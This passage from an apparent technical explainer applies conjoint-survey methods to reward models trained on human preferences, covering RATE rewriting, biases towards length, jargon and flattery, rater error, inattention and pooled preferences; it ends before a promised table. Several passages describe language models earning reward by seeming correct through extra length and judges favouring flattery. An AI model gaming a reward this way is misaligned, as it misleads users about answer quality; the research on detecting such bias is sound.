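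Researchers can reduce masking by showing more attributes, but this gives people more to read. They can also test for masking. Bansak and colleagues showed people some of a candidate's attributes and asked them to guess others, such as the name of the candidate's primary school. The researchers treated an attribute as unrelated if none of the attributes shown changed the guesses by more than 7 percentage points. A developer could do the same with text by asking readers how likely a long answer and a short one are to be correct.

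A developer should generally estimate how much length is worth to readers who know whether the answer is correct. Otherwise, the language model can earn the reward for seeming correct by writing more. In clinical answers, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the responses people preferred were systematically longer, and that preference was negatively associated with the qualities most important for safety. This could be because readers took length as a sign of thoroughness, or because the longer answers had other attractive qualities.

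*compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's website for comparing chatbots, also warns that style is hard to separate from genuine preference. Some users may not read both responses carefully and may choose based on length, tone or formatting.

Another problem with showing every combination of attributes is that some are implausible. In tables, odd combinations seem to disturb people less than researchers feared. In an eye-tracking study, 147 people chose between political candidates and between immigrants. Combinations such as a doctor whose education ended with an undergraduate degree hardly changed where they looked or what they chose, and they seem to have considered the entries mostly one at a time. This result is less reassuring for prose, where a contradiction between two sentences can spoil both. Some combinations can't be written at all, such as a 20-word answer that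 explains ten examples.

### Comparing texts that differ in one attribute

An attribute of a text is latent, meaning that someone has to judge it from the words. Let W be 1 if a response has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. The simplest way to measure the attribute's effect on a reward model's scores is to subtract the average score of responses with W = 0 from the average for those with W = 1. This has the omitted-variable problem again. If negative film reviews contain more typing errors, a reward model that gives lower scores for errors will seem to give lower scores for negativity.

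The quantity of interest is the average treatment effect:

ATE = E[ R(x, Y(1)) − R(x, Y(0)) ]

R is the reward, x is the prompt, and Y(1) and Y(0) are two versions of a response that differ only in the attribute. E is the average over prompts and responses. The data contain only one version of each response, so the analyst has to estimate the reward of the other.

One approach is to compare existing texts that differ in the property but match in everything else. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) describes a trade-off between fidelity, which is how fully the analyst's description captures the rest of the text, and overlap, which is whether similar texts exist both with and without the property. If the description records only topic and length, for example, differences in tone can bias the result. Recording every word would remove this kind of bias, but then no two different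 texts would match.

The other approach is to write the missing version.

### Why RATE rewrites a response twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, use a language model to write it. The difficulty is that the language model also changes things it was told to leave alone. GPT-4o, for example, nearly always corrects typing errors. To remove the effect of these unwanted changes, RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) works as follows:

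1. Take a response that has the attribute, and ask the language model to remove the attribute and change nothing else.
2. Ask it to put the attribute back into the rewritten response, again changing nothing else.
3. Subtract the reward of the first rewrite from the reward of the second.
4. For responses that start without the attribute, add it first and then remove it, and subtract in the opposite order.
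5. Average the differences.

The original response serves only as a starting point, and its own score is never used.

In one test, Reber and colleagues measured how starting a film review with a vowel affects a reward model's score. The true effect is almost certainly near zero. They added typing errors only to reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also corrected the errors, which raised the score to −5.6. Comparing these two versions suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2.0. When GPT-4o rewrote the review again to start with a vowel, the errors stayed corrected and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites therefore gives an effect of zero, as expected.

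To see the general argument, write the reward as

R = g(W, Z) + h(ξ)

where Z stands for features that rewriting leaves alone, such as the topic, and ξ for features it may change, such as spelling. Let ξ₀ be those features in the original, ξ₁ in the first rewrite and ξ₂ in the second. For a response that starts with the attribute, the two possible comparisons are:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
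| Original minus first rewrite | g(1, Z) − g(0, Z) + h(ξ₀) − h(ξ₁) |
| Second rewrite minus first rewrite | g(1, Z) − g(0, Z) + h(ξ₂) − h(ξ₁) |

If unwanted changes follow the same distribution in both rewrites, h(ξ₂) and h(ξ₁) have the same average, so they cancel and leave the effect of the attribute. This requires that the unwanted changes not depend on whether the language model is adding or removing the attribute, and that the attribute not interact with features such as spelling. Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased under these conditions, which they present as sufficient but not necessary.

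In the vowel test, the simple comparison of averages and the single rewrite both gave increasingly negative effects as the share of misspelled words rose, while RATE stayed near zero. A second test used a program that classifies reviews as positive or negative, so length should hardly affect its output. Reber and colleagues raised the share of positive reviews that were long from 50 to 100 per cent, and did the reverse for negative ones. The simple comparison's estimate changed a lot, the single rewrite's fell slightly below zero, and RATE's stayed the same. In a third test, on 5,148 responses, the simple comparison's estimate of the effect of helpfulness rose as helpfulness became more correlated with complexity, while RATE's remained nearly constant.

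These tests support the method where the unwanted changes are things like spelling, which a language model corrects whether it is adding or removing the property. Length is harder to isolate, because a language model asked for a longer answer tends to add information, and one asked for a shorter answer has to take something out. If lengthening adds facts worth 0.3, shortening removes them again, and length itself is worth −0.1, RATE's estimate for length is 0.2.

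A single rewrite can also overstate the effect of length. One of the paper's samples is a rough list of the advantages of solid-state drives, which a reward model scored at 0.134. GPT-4o's longer version was tidier and scored 0.174. After GPT-4o shortened it again, the list scored 0.163 and still contained an explanation that the original had lacked. The estimated effect of length is 0.040 from the single rewrite and 0.010 from RATE, which compares the two rewrites. Much of the 0.040 gain seems to have come from tidying and explaining.

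For several leading reward models, RATE gave much smaller effects of length than the simple comparison did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of simple comparisons. This is plausible because long answers often contain more information, and a reward model can score them higher for that without being biased towards length. But RATE measures the effect of the particular words that GPT-4o adds and removes, and lengthening answers in another way could have a different effect.

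The instruction given to the language model is part of the attribute's definition, so rewrites made with "Make this more helpful" and "make this more helpful by adding relevant information" measure different things. Some attributes also don't apply to some texts. When GPT-4o was told to make a neutral question about folding clothes negative, it produced a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size".

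### Measured effects of length, style and flattery

RATE measures a reward model's preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared models' preferences with people's, using pairs of rewritten responses. It tested length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and excessive agreement with the user. For each attribute, three people judged each of 100 pairs. Four reward models and three general language models acting as judges compared the same responses.

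The reward models chose the longer version in 60.1 per cent of pairs and the version with a list in 89.5 per cent. People chose lists about as often. Jargon and vagueness are more worrying, because the reward models chose them much more often than people did, and jargon can make an answer sound expert without making it more useful.

The reward models were no more susceptible to flattery than people, who chose the flattering version about half the time. The language-model judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it in roughly 75 to 85 per cent of pairs. With 100 pairs, a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, though the figure may not apply to newer models.

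On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 per cent of pairs. This figure is hard to interpret because, if people were indifferent between two versions, the majority vote of three people would be random, and even a perfect reward model would disagree with it half the time. The difference between how often people and reward models chose the altered version is better evidence of bias, and it averaged 20.5 percentage points.

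Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked at 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one response used a list, people had chosen that response 65.5 per cent of the time, and when only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4 per cent of the time. In the controlled pairs, jargon was less favourably associated with people's choices, and lists were more favourably associated with them. The omitted-variable formula predicts the result for jargon if jargon in ordinary answers tends to come with expertise that readers value. Lists may have stood out more in the controlled pairs because little else differed.

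Revel and colleagues tested tone by rewriting responses to sound more positive. The reward model's preferences then often matched the original human choices less well. Unintended changes in meaning could have contributed to this result, since the researchers didn't compare the rewrites with second rewrites.

### Training reward models on edited answers

Edited answers can also become training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither response had a given attribute, such as jargon, and added it to the response that people had rejected. They then retrained the reward models to prefer the chosen response to this altered one. The average gap between people and reward models fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, but agreement with the human majority didn't improve for every attribute:

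| Attribute | Change in disagreement with the human majority (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

The reward models initially gave lists about the right weight and flattery slightly too little, so the retraining overcorrected. The new pairs contain no evidence about how much people like lists, because people had rejected the response before anyone added a list, and the new label only repeats that judgment. But the list is in the losing response in every new pair, so training lowers its weight regardless of what readers think.

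In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) have a language model list the attributes that should matter, such as factual accuracy and relevance, rather than those that should not. The language model then rewrites answers to make one of these attributes better or worse, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that these edits have side effects. Making an answer clearer may also make it longer, so the reward model could learn to reward length.

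To counter this, they also show the reward model each pair of answers with an unrelated question. Two answers about colds are equally useless to someone asking about tax, so the model should score them the same. Training penalises any difference between the scores, including one due to length or style.

Bradley–Terry reward models trained this way, built on Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, scored 85.5 per cent on RewardBench, compared with 79.1 for ordinary training and 83.5 for an earlier method of making reward models robust. But on the benchmark's hard chat questions, the new method scored lower than the earlier one, 65.8 against 69.2. A version of the new method that compares two answers directly was more accurate than the earlier method on 21 of 23 kinds of change that preserve meaning, such as paraphrasing or stray punctuation.

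The unrelated questions remove the reward model's preference for length only if the model treats length the same way in off-topic and relevant answers. A neural network could learn to ignore length in off-topic answers and still reward it in relevant ones. The test results suggest that what the model learns from off-topic answers partly carries over to relevant ones, but the training data don't guarantee this.

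A larger objection applies if the aim is to estimate part-worths. The method assumes that only the attributes listed by a language model affect the true reward. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people liked responses formatted as lists. If formatting isn't among the chosen attributes, a reward model trained to ignore it will be more robust but less faithful to those readers. The developer may want this, but the resulting values then come partly from the developer's decision and not only from people's choices.

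### Finding attributes in the choices

An analyst can reduce the risk of omission by searching the data for attributes instead of writing a list. Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart (2025), in *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences*, give a language model batches of preferred and rejected responses and ask what might explain the choices. After merging duplicates, the language model marks which response in each pair better fits each attribute. Logistic regression then estimates the weights in each domain d:

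β(d) = b + s(d)

The vector b contains the weights shared by all domains, and s(d) contains one domain's departures from them. For example, concealment might matter for questions about safety but not for recipes. A penalty sets many weights to zero. With a weight of 0.4, a one-unit advantage on that attribute raises a 50 per cent chance of being chosen to about 60 per cent.

To test the weights, Calderon and colleagues told language models to write responses with the attributes that a particular judge seemed to value most. The judge consistently preferred these responses. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to old choices because the researchers deliberately changed the attributes. But the instruction changes several attributes together and may change others that nobody named, so the test doesn't confirm any single weight. The penalty can also credit one attribute with the value of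 another that nearly always occurs with it.

*SparseRM* (2025) looks for attributes inside a language model using a sparse autoencoder, a network that translates the model's internal activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any one text. It keeps the features whose frequency differs most between preferred and rejected responses. This can find attributes that no analyst would think of, but it still only compares averages. If people prefer expert responses and experts use long words, a feature for long words could be kept even though the words themselves don't affect the choice.

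Another method looks directly for the reward model's mistakes, without a list of attributes. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) start with a language model trained to write responses that people prefer. At each token, they steer it towards likely continuations that the reward model scores badly. This often produces a good response with a low score, which they add to the training data with the correct label. Retraining made the reward model more robust on average to padding, repetition, misspelling and capital letters. However, someone still has to work out which attribute caused each mistake.

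Finding an attribute inside a reward model doesn't show that the model rewards it. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, trained simple classifiers to read attributes such as correctness and verbosity from reward models' internal activity. For one reward model based on Llama 3.1, the classifiers were 72.6 per cent accurate for correctness and 82.2 per cent for verbosity. A reward model that represents verbosity accurately could still penalise it or not use it at all.

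### Changing one sentence

These problems are worse for segments, because a sentence has several attributes and other sentences depend on it. The earlier answer is an example: "No, antibiotics do not cure a cold. Viruses cause colds, and antibiotics act on bacteria. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention gives the same advice."

If someone deletes the first sentence, "the same advice" in the third sentence no longer refers to any advice, so the comparison measures the damage to the third sentence as well as the loss of the first. An editor could repair the third sentence by writing that the agency says antibiotics don't cure colds, but this puts the deleted content back, and the comparison then measures almost nothing.

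Swapping sentences has the same problem. If the first sentence becomes "Yes, antibiotics cure a cold", that sentence is false, the last one falsely claims that a health agency agrees, and the explanation in the middle contradicts the opening.

Deleting a sentence from an answer also shortens the answer. To hold length fixed, a researcher could replace the sentence with equally long filler. Suppose the full answer has a utility of 2.0, the answer with its second sentence deleted has 1.6, and the answer with that sentence replaced by filler has 1.3. The second sentence is then worth 0.4 compared with nothing and 0.7 compared with filler. Neither comparison isolates the value of length, because added words also add content, even if that content is useless.

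For training, 0.4 is the relevant figure, because a language model can simply leave the sentence out, which makes the extra length a real drawback of including it. Someone who wants to know how much readers value what the sentence says may prefer 0.7, provided that the filler doesn't annoy readers for some other reason.

Rewriting twice, as RATE does, can remove some of the side effects. A language model could delete the sentence and smooth the surrounding text, then restore the sentence and smooth the text again. Comparing these two versions cancels any general polishing, but not repairs that only a deletion requires, such as replacing a pronoun whose noun has gone. RATE is therefore most reliable for sentences that the rest of the answer barely refers to, such as a closing citation, and least reliable for an opening claim that everything else depends on.

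## How do noise, inattention and context distort the estimates?

Even when two answers differ in only one sentence, the choice between them can be noisy, because people who face the same choice twice often pick differently. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, measured this inconsistency by rerunning eight published conjoint studies on subjects such as housing, climate agreements and immigration. Respondents made five choices and then saw the first pair again, with the two profiles' positions swapped. Depending on the study, they picked the same profile both times in 73.0 to 80.7 per cent of cases, whereas random choices would match 50 per cent of the time. None of the 9,472 people in the project's surveys reported noticing a repeated question.

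### From repeated answers to an error rate

Clayton and colleagues assume that each person prefers one of the two profiles but reports the other with probability τ, which they call swapping error. Two reports agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

(1 − τ)² + τ² = 1 − 2τ(1 − τ)

At τ = 0.15 this is 74.5 per cent. Such errors pull every share of choices towards one half:

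observed share = τ + (1 − 2τ) × true share

Suppose adding a source raises an answer's true share from 50 to 70 per cent. With τ = 0.15, the observed share rises from 50 to only 64 per cent, so a 20-point effect looks like a 14-point one. Every effect on choice shares shrinks to the same fraction of its true size, 1 − 2τ, which is 70 per cent here. Dividing the observed effect by 1 − 2τ therefore recovers the true effect.

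The correction needs an estimate of τ, which researchers can get by asking each person one question twice. For old surveys without repeated questions, Clayton and colleagues measured how often a person's choices agreed between tasks that differed in seven attributes, six, five and so on, then extrapolated to zero differences. The result was close to the directly measured rate in all eight studies. The content of a pair seemed to have little effect on the error rate, since agreement rates for 48 pairs of news articles had a correlation of only 0.23 between two separate samples. Error rates did differ between kinds of people, so comparing groups requires a separate τ for each.

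Showing readers the same pair twice can also show why the correct answer gets 69 per cent of choices. If every reader has a 69 per cent chance of choosing it each time, readers would repeat their own choice only 57 per cent of the time (0.69² + 0.31²). If every reader has a firm preference, they would always repeat their choice. A rate near 77 per cent would mean that readers differ from one another and are also inconsistent in their own choices.

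There is much less evidence for AI responses. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, and ten of them repeated a total of 75 judgements three days later. They preferred the same answer 68.0 per cent of the time, which implies a τ of 0.20 and effects shrunk to 60 per cent of their size. Agreement was 73.9 per cent when they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6 per cent when they had called it "slightly better", but these rates come from only 46 and 29 comparisons, so the gap could be due to chance. Some disagreements may also have been changes to "about the same", in which case the swapping formula would overstate the error.

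Agreement between different people is a poor substitute for giving the same person the same comparison twice. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports that pairs of experts agreed on 71.4 per cent of comparisons between AI-written reports, and treats this as a practical upper bound for a model trained on their labels. But a model could exceed that figure. If the experts had identical preferences and each made errors 17 per cent of the time, they would agree equally often, and a model that predicted those preferences perfectly would match a single expert's label 83 per cent of the time.

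### What errors do to a fitted reward

Swapping error shrinks effects on choice shares equally, but a reward model is fitted to log-odds, which do not shrink equally. The table takes pairs of antibiotic answers that differ in one attribute, with τ = 0.15:

| Attribute | True part-worth | Share without errors | Share with errors | Fitted part-worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 2.0 | 88% | 77% | 1.19 |
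| Source | 0.8 | 69% | 63% | 0.55 |
| Shortness | 0.4 | 60% | 57% | 0.28 |

The smaller part-worths shrink to almost 70 per cent of their original size, while that of correctness shrinks to 59 per cent. Correctness therefore seems to be worth 2.2 sources instead of 2.5.

Inattention distorts the estimates most for serious faults. Readers who would never knowingly choose an answer with a toxic dose still pick it 15 per cent of the time because they aren't paying attention, so the fitted penalty can't exceed ln(0.85/0.15), or 1.73. A helpful sentence worth 0.3 gets a fitted value of 0.21, so nine such sentences would outweigh the toxic dose in the fitted scores. A developer who knows τ can avoid this by putting the Bradley–Terry probability into the formula for the observed share and fitting that formula to the choices.

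A reward model's accuracy may barely fall when label errors shrink the gaps between its scores. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on Anthropic's preference data after reversing some of the labels at random. For a model with 86 million parameters, the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses halved when 16 per cent of the labels were reversed. For one with 2 billion, it halved at 33 per cent. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10 per cent of the labels reversed. A small drop is to be expected, because shrinking a gap doesn't change which response scores higher. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) had already found that predicted win probabilities gather around 50 per cent as label errors increase.

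Two of Wu's other results are more troubling for estimating the value of parts. Reversing the labels on the 30 per cent of pairs with the smallest gaps did far more damage than reversing those on the 30 per cent with the largest, and raters are most likely to waver on close pairs. The correlation between scores and length also rose as errors increased, from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 when half were reversed and there was nothing left to learn from them. So errors can shift credit towards length as well as shrink the rewards.

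Asking raters to explain their choices may not expose mistakes. Wu had 50 people choose between AI responses and then showed them the response they had rejected, labelled as their choice. They failed to notice the swap in 91 per cent of 200 trials, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected response. This doesn't show that the first choice was random, since people may trust what the screen tells them.

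*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that rater error isn't symmetric. One person in the PRISM dataset scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In a second dataset, on harmful requests, the less consistent half of the raters scored harm 13 points lower on average on a 100-point scale. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict for 18.6 per cent of the prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this pattern as a bias towards permissiveness, but symmetric carelessness could produce some of it, because random scores average 50 and would lower the mean wherever careful raters score well above that.

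### Attributes that people ignore

Many people never consider some of the attributes, which researchers call attribute non-attendance. This differs from swapping error, in which a rater considers every attribute but then makes a mistake. *Non-Attendance to Attribute Non-Attendance in Stated Preference Research* (Hindsley, Morgan and Whitehead, 2026) cites a review of 32 articles in which an average of 47 per cent of respondents attended to every attribute, with a range of 6 to 100 per cent.

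If 40 per cent of readers never notice whether an answer has a source and the rest value one at 0.8, readers choose the sourced answer 61 per cent of the time and the fitted part-worth is 0.46. They would choose it just as often if every reader noticed the source and valued it at 0.46. The two cases need different rewards if the developer wants to serve readers who would care about a source once it was pointed out.

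Researchers detect non-attendance mainly by asking people which attributes they ignored or by inferring it from their choices. People may not know what they ignored, and their answers depend on the survey. In *Mode and Frame Matter*, which compared ways of recruiting and questioning people, about 11 per cent of one group said they had ignored the cost, against 24 per cent of another. To infer non-attendance from choices, researchers can use a latent class model, which estimates how common each pattern of attending and ignoring is and fixes the weight of an ignored attribute at zero. With six attributes, there are 2⁶ = 64 such patterns.

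The usual version of this model gives everyone who attends to an attribute the same weight. If that weight is 0.8, a person whose true weight is 0.1 fits better in the class whose weight is zero. Hess, Stathopoulos and Campbell (2013) describe this problem in *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much*. When Arora, Quaife and colleagues let the weights vary continuously among those who attend, the estimated rates of non-attendance fell (*Discrete choice analysis of health worker job preferences in Ethiopia*, 2022).

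High non-attendance rates from the simpler model therefore call for caution. *Attribute nonattendance in COVID‐19 vaccine choice* used that model and found that only 9.47 per cent of people considered every attribute and that 73.30 per cent ignored price. *Random taste heterogeneity in discrete choice models* (2018) applied a more flexible model to travel choices and found non-attendance only for waiting time, at about 23 per cent. Even that result might have arisen because the model did not allow positive values for waiting.

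Some people ignore all the attributes of the options. *Does fare communication format matter?* (2026) found that 11.3 per cent of respondents chose the same option in all eight of its tasks, although its main results didn't depend on them. When there are two options, choosing at random has the same effect on the shares as swapping error. If 24 per cent of raters choose at random, the shares look as if everyone had an error rate of 12 per cent. Hindsley and colleagues estimated that 24 per cent of 906 people who chose between plans for a bay in Florida responded at random. Allowing for this raised the coefficients of the environmental attributes by 20 to 28 per cent and that of the tax by 50 per cent, so the estimated willingness to pay, which is the ratio of the two, fell by 15 to 20 per cent. Ratios protect against noise that scales every utility difference equally, but random responding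 doesn't scale them equally.

For a dense reward, selective inattention is worse than random responding because it can erase the estimated value of particular parts. If 40 per cent of readers stop before the last paragraph, the estimated value of a citation there falls by about 40 per cent, and so does the penalty for a mistake. Training a language model on these rewards would do less to discourage mistakes near the end.

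Eye-tracking could help separate a sentence that readers skipped from one they read but didn't value. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, recorded the eye movements of 24 people as they read pairs of AI responses and chose between them. Reading patterns differed between preferred and rejected responses. But people may look longer at a passage because they like it or because it confuses them, so reading time alone doesn't measure value.

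### What happens as attributes are added

In *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment*, Fu and Li (2025) argue that surveys exaggerate effects by drawing attention to the few attributes they show. In their model, a person's weights on the attributes they consider add up to 1. If a survey includes only attributes that carry 40 per cent of the weight in real decisions, each gets 1/0.4 = 2.5 times its normal weight.

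In one experiment, 1,200 Americans chose between political candidates described by two to ten attributes. The estimated effect of a candidate's gender was 0.15 with two attributes, 0.10 with four, 0.03 with six, −0.08 with eight and −0.02 with ten. Across 67 earlier experiments, gender also had a smaller effect when the profiles had more attributes.

However, an attribute's effect on choices can shrink without any change in attention. If two antibiotic answers differ only in length, a part-worth of 0.4 for shortness raises the shorter answer's chance of being chosen by 9.9 percentage points. If correctness also varies at random, the average gain is 7.1 points, because correctness largely determines many of the choices. The part-worth is still 0.4, and a correctly fitted choice model would recover it.

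The change of sign is harder to explain this way. Fu and Li attribute it to salience, the tendency to give more weight to whatever stands out. In their model, an attribute stands out if its level differs from the options' average by a large percentage. Suppose one answer has 100 words and 8 facts and the other has 300 words and 10 facts. Length differs from its average by 50 per cent and the number of facts by 11 per cent, so length is more salient. If the two attributes normally count equally and the reader halves the weight of the less salient one, length gets two thirds of the total weight.

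Salience can distort even a choice between two options, because people contrast each with the other. How much credit it shifts between parts depends on the rival, so the same 100 words would matter less beside a 120-word answer. To test the salience explanation, Fu and Li repeated the experiment with only small differences between candidates, and the gender effect stayed positive throughout. But it moved irregularly, from 0.45 with two attributes to 0.10 with eight and 0.27 with ten, so chance may account for much of the pattern. In data on hotel rooms with 4 to 22 attributes, internet access was always the most important attribute, while the signs for minor ones such as the pillow were unstable, and few of those estimates were statistically significant. Estimates of large part-worths therefore look more reliable than estimates of small ones, which probably include those of ordinary sentences.

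### Levels, positions and long sessions

The number of levels can also change an attribute's apparent importance. Suppose a reader ranks answers by correctness and breaks ties by choosing the shorter one. With two levels of each attribute, the four possible answers score 4, 3, 2 and 1 from best to worst. Correct answers average 2 points more than wrong ones, and short answers average 1 point more than long ones, so correctness accounts for two thirds of the total importance. Adding a middle level of correctness, "one slip", makes six possible answers without changing the reader's preferences or the best and worst levels. The gap between correct and wrong answers grows to 4 points while the gap for length stays at 1, so correctness now accounts for 80 per cent.

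Dick Wittink and colleagues found this number-of-levels effect in marketing experiments. In one, using five prices instead of three over the same range raised the relative importance of price by about seven percentage points. Fitting a choice model instead of averaging ranks removes the arithmetic cause in the example, but it wouldn't remove a psychological cause, if people pay more attention to whatever varies most often. This attention effect can also occur with pairs, where it would shift credit towards properties with many gradations, such as length.

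Position can affect choices even when the options are identical. In a classic experiment that Wu recounts, people compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position as a reason. Such an effect can occur with only two options, but the usual estimates of an AMCE rely on the assumption that it doesn't. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon, 2026) lists the absence of order effects and of carryover between tasks among the standard assumptions.

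Suppose being on the left adds 0.5 to an answer's log-odds. If sides are assigned at random, a true gap of 0.8 appears as 0.75, a small and nearly uniform loss. If one model's answers always appear on the left, the whole 0.5 is added to the estimated value of whatever that model does more often, such as citing sources. Recording the side and giving it its own column in the regression solves this, provided the side varies.

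Fatigue seems to be a smaller problem in table-based surveys. In a 2018 study, Kirk Bansak and colleagues gave people up to 30 conjoint tasks, and the estimates changed little. A table takes seconds to read and an AI response may take minutes, so raters of long texts could tire sooner. Tired raters make more errors, which mostly shrinks the estimated rewards. If every session starts with easy prompts and ends with hard ones, the estimates shrink more for parts typical of responses to hard prompts.

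### When there is a third option

Two well-known context effects occur only when people have at least three options. Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky demonstrated both in *Choice in Context* (1992). In the attraction effect, adding an inferior option makes people more likely to choose the better option it resembles. Simonson and Tversky offered one group six dollars or an elegant pen, and 36 per cent took the pen. When another group could also choose a plainly worse pen, 46 per cent took the elegant pen and 2 per cent took the worse one.

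The compromise effect makes people more likely to choose an option when it is in the middle. People split evenly between a camera at $170 and a better one at $240. When a third camera at $470 was added, 57 per cent chose the middle one and 22 per cent the cheapest. Under the logistic formula, a new option can reduce the shares of the first two, but the ratio between those shares should stay the same. Here the ratio of the middle camera's share to the cheapest one's rose from 1 to 2.6. That is a change of 0.95 in the log-odds, more than the value of a source in the antibiotic example.

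Raters who see only two responses at a time can't show either effect within a single comparison. But some developers have raters rank several responses and then split the ranking into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT in 2022 with four to nine responses per prompt. An answer of medium length might then do well because it lay between a short one and a long one, and a dense reward would credit its sentences for an advantage the answer wouldn't have without the other two.

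### Choices without consequences

Most conjoint respondents never receive what they choose. In 2005, Min Ding, Rajdeep Grewal and John Liechty used a Chinese restaurant to test whether this matters. Some diners made hypothetical choices between dinner specials, while others knew they would get, and pay for, a dish they had chosen. The researchers then predicted each diner's choice from a larger set of dishes, and were right for 48 per cent of the diners with real stakes and 26 per cent of those without.

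Hypothetical choices can still match real behaviour well. Some Swiss towns used to vote on individual applications for citizenship, after sending voters a leaflet about each applicant. In 2015, Jens Hainmueller, Dominik Hangartner and Teppei Yamamoto compared those votes with a survey that described imaginary applicants by the same attributes. When respondents saw two applicants side by side, the estimated effects of these attributes were within two percentage points of the real ones on average.

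Fu and Li attribute this success to the match between the survey and the leaflet, which led both groups to consider the same things. They contrast it with a study in Brazil, where voters punished corruption in a survey but not after receiving the same information about their own mayor. A real election involves much that the survey left out.

Raters of AI responses are in a weaker position to judge than the Swiss respondents. They often judge answers to other people's questions and don't act on the advice. Someone paid to read also has less reason to mind extra words than a user in a hurry. Hindsley and colleagues mention a related interpretation of environmental surveys, that people ignore the cost because they won't have to pay it. If raters behave similarly, a dense reward would understate the harm from wasted time and from errors that users discover later, and would instead credit qualities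 that a reader notices immediately.

Choices are more realistic when people judge answers to their own questions, as they did in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Existing reward models predicted these users' clear preferences only 58.8 per cent of the time on average. A small model with about a dozen attributes, fitted to other participants' choices in the same study, predicted them 72.8 per cent of the time. Part of the gap probably reflects the study's subject, whether an assistant should use what it remembers about a person. The existing models were substantially more likely than the users to choose answers that used such memories.

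## Whose values does a pooled estimate describe?

Most of the calculations so far used the same part-worths for all readers. Real raters differ, but developers usually fit one reward model to all the raters' choices.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe compare two answers that are alike except that one is 100 words shorter. Ana and Ben mildly prefer the shorter answer. Chloe needs the detail and strongly prefers the longer one.

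| | Weight on 100 fewer words | Chance of choosing the short answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.5 | 62% |
| Ben | 0.5 | 62% |
| Chloe | −3.0 | 5% |
| Pooled | −0.28 | 43% |

The pooled weight is the log-odds of 43 per cent. A language model trained on it would learn to write longer answers, although two of the three raters prefer shorter ones.

The pooled weight also differs from the average of the three weights, which is −0.67. Once Chloe almost never chooses the short answer, disliking it more hardly changes the pooled weight. If the weights were 2, 2 and −6, their average would still be −0.67, but raters would choose the short answer 59 per cent of the time, so the pooled weight would be positive.

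The pooled estimate also depends on how much the answers in each pair differ. If one answer is 300 words shorter, the three utility differences become 1.5, 1.5 and −9, and the short answer wins 55 per cent of choices. The pooled weight of −0.28 per 100 words cut predicts only 30 per cent. A developer whose pairs differed little in length would therefore conclude that people like long answers, while one whose pairs differed a lot would conclude the opposite. Cutting every rater's noise to a third would have the same effect as tripling the difference in length. When differences in utility are small compared with the noise, the pooled estimate is close to the average weight. When they are large, each rater nearly always chooses the answer they prefer, so the estimate follows the majority's preference.

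### The average marginal component effect

Political scientists usually avoid fitting a utility model and average the choices directly. In 2014, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, defined the quantity that most of them now report, the average marginal component effect (AMCE). Let Y_i(a, r, b) be 1 if person i would choose a profile with level a of some attribute and levels r of the others over a rival profile b, and 0 otherwise. The AMCE of changing a₀ to a₁ is

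AMCE = E[ Y_i(a₁, r, b) − Y_i(a₀, r, b) ]

where E averages over people, over the other attributes r and over the rivals b. Three assumptions make it possible to estimate this from a survey:

- **Stability and no carryover.** A person would make the same choice between two profiles whatever pairs came before or after. Researchers can check this by comparing the first task with later ones.
- **No profile-order effects.** Swapping the positions of the two profiles doesn't change which one the person picks.
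- **Randomisation.** The researcher assigns attributes at random, and every combination under study has some chance of appearing.

If the researcher also draws the attributes independently, the AMCE is the share of profiles with a₁ that people chose minus the share with a₀ that they chose. When the researcher rules out some combinations, the average covers only the combinations of other attributes that could occur with both levels. In one experiment, for example, immigrants who were doctors always had at least two years of college, so a comparison between doctors and another profession has to leave out immigrants with less education.

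This method needs surprisingly little data. In another experiment, 311 people each judged six pairs of presidential candidates described by eight attributes. The survey showed at most 2 per cent of the 186,624 possible candidates, but each level of each attribute appeared hundreds of times.

Estimating the AMCE also requires no theory of how people choose. Hainmueller and colleagues point out that respondents might add up values, compare one attribute at a time or settle for the first acceptable option. Molitor and colleagues note that the usual regression estimates the AMCE correctly even if preferences aren't additive.

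In return, the AMCE describes less than a part-worth does. It gives the average effect of an attribute on choices in a particular set of contests, so it can change when nobody's preferences do. The table shows this for readers with identical, additive part-worths, first when half of the antibiotic answers are correct and then when 90 per cent are:

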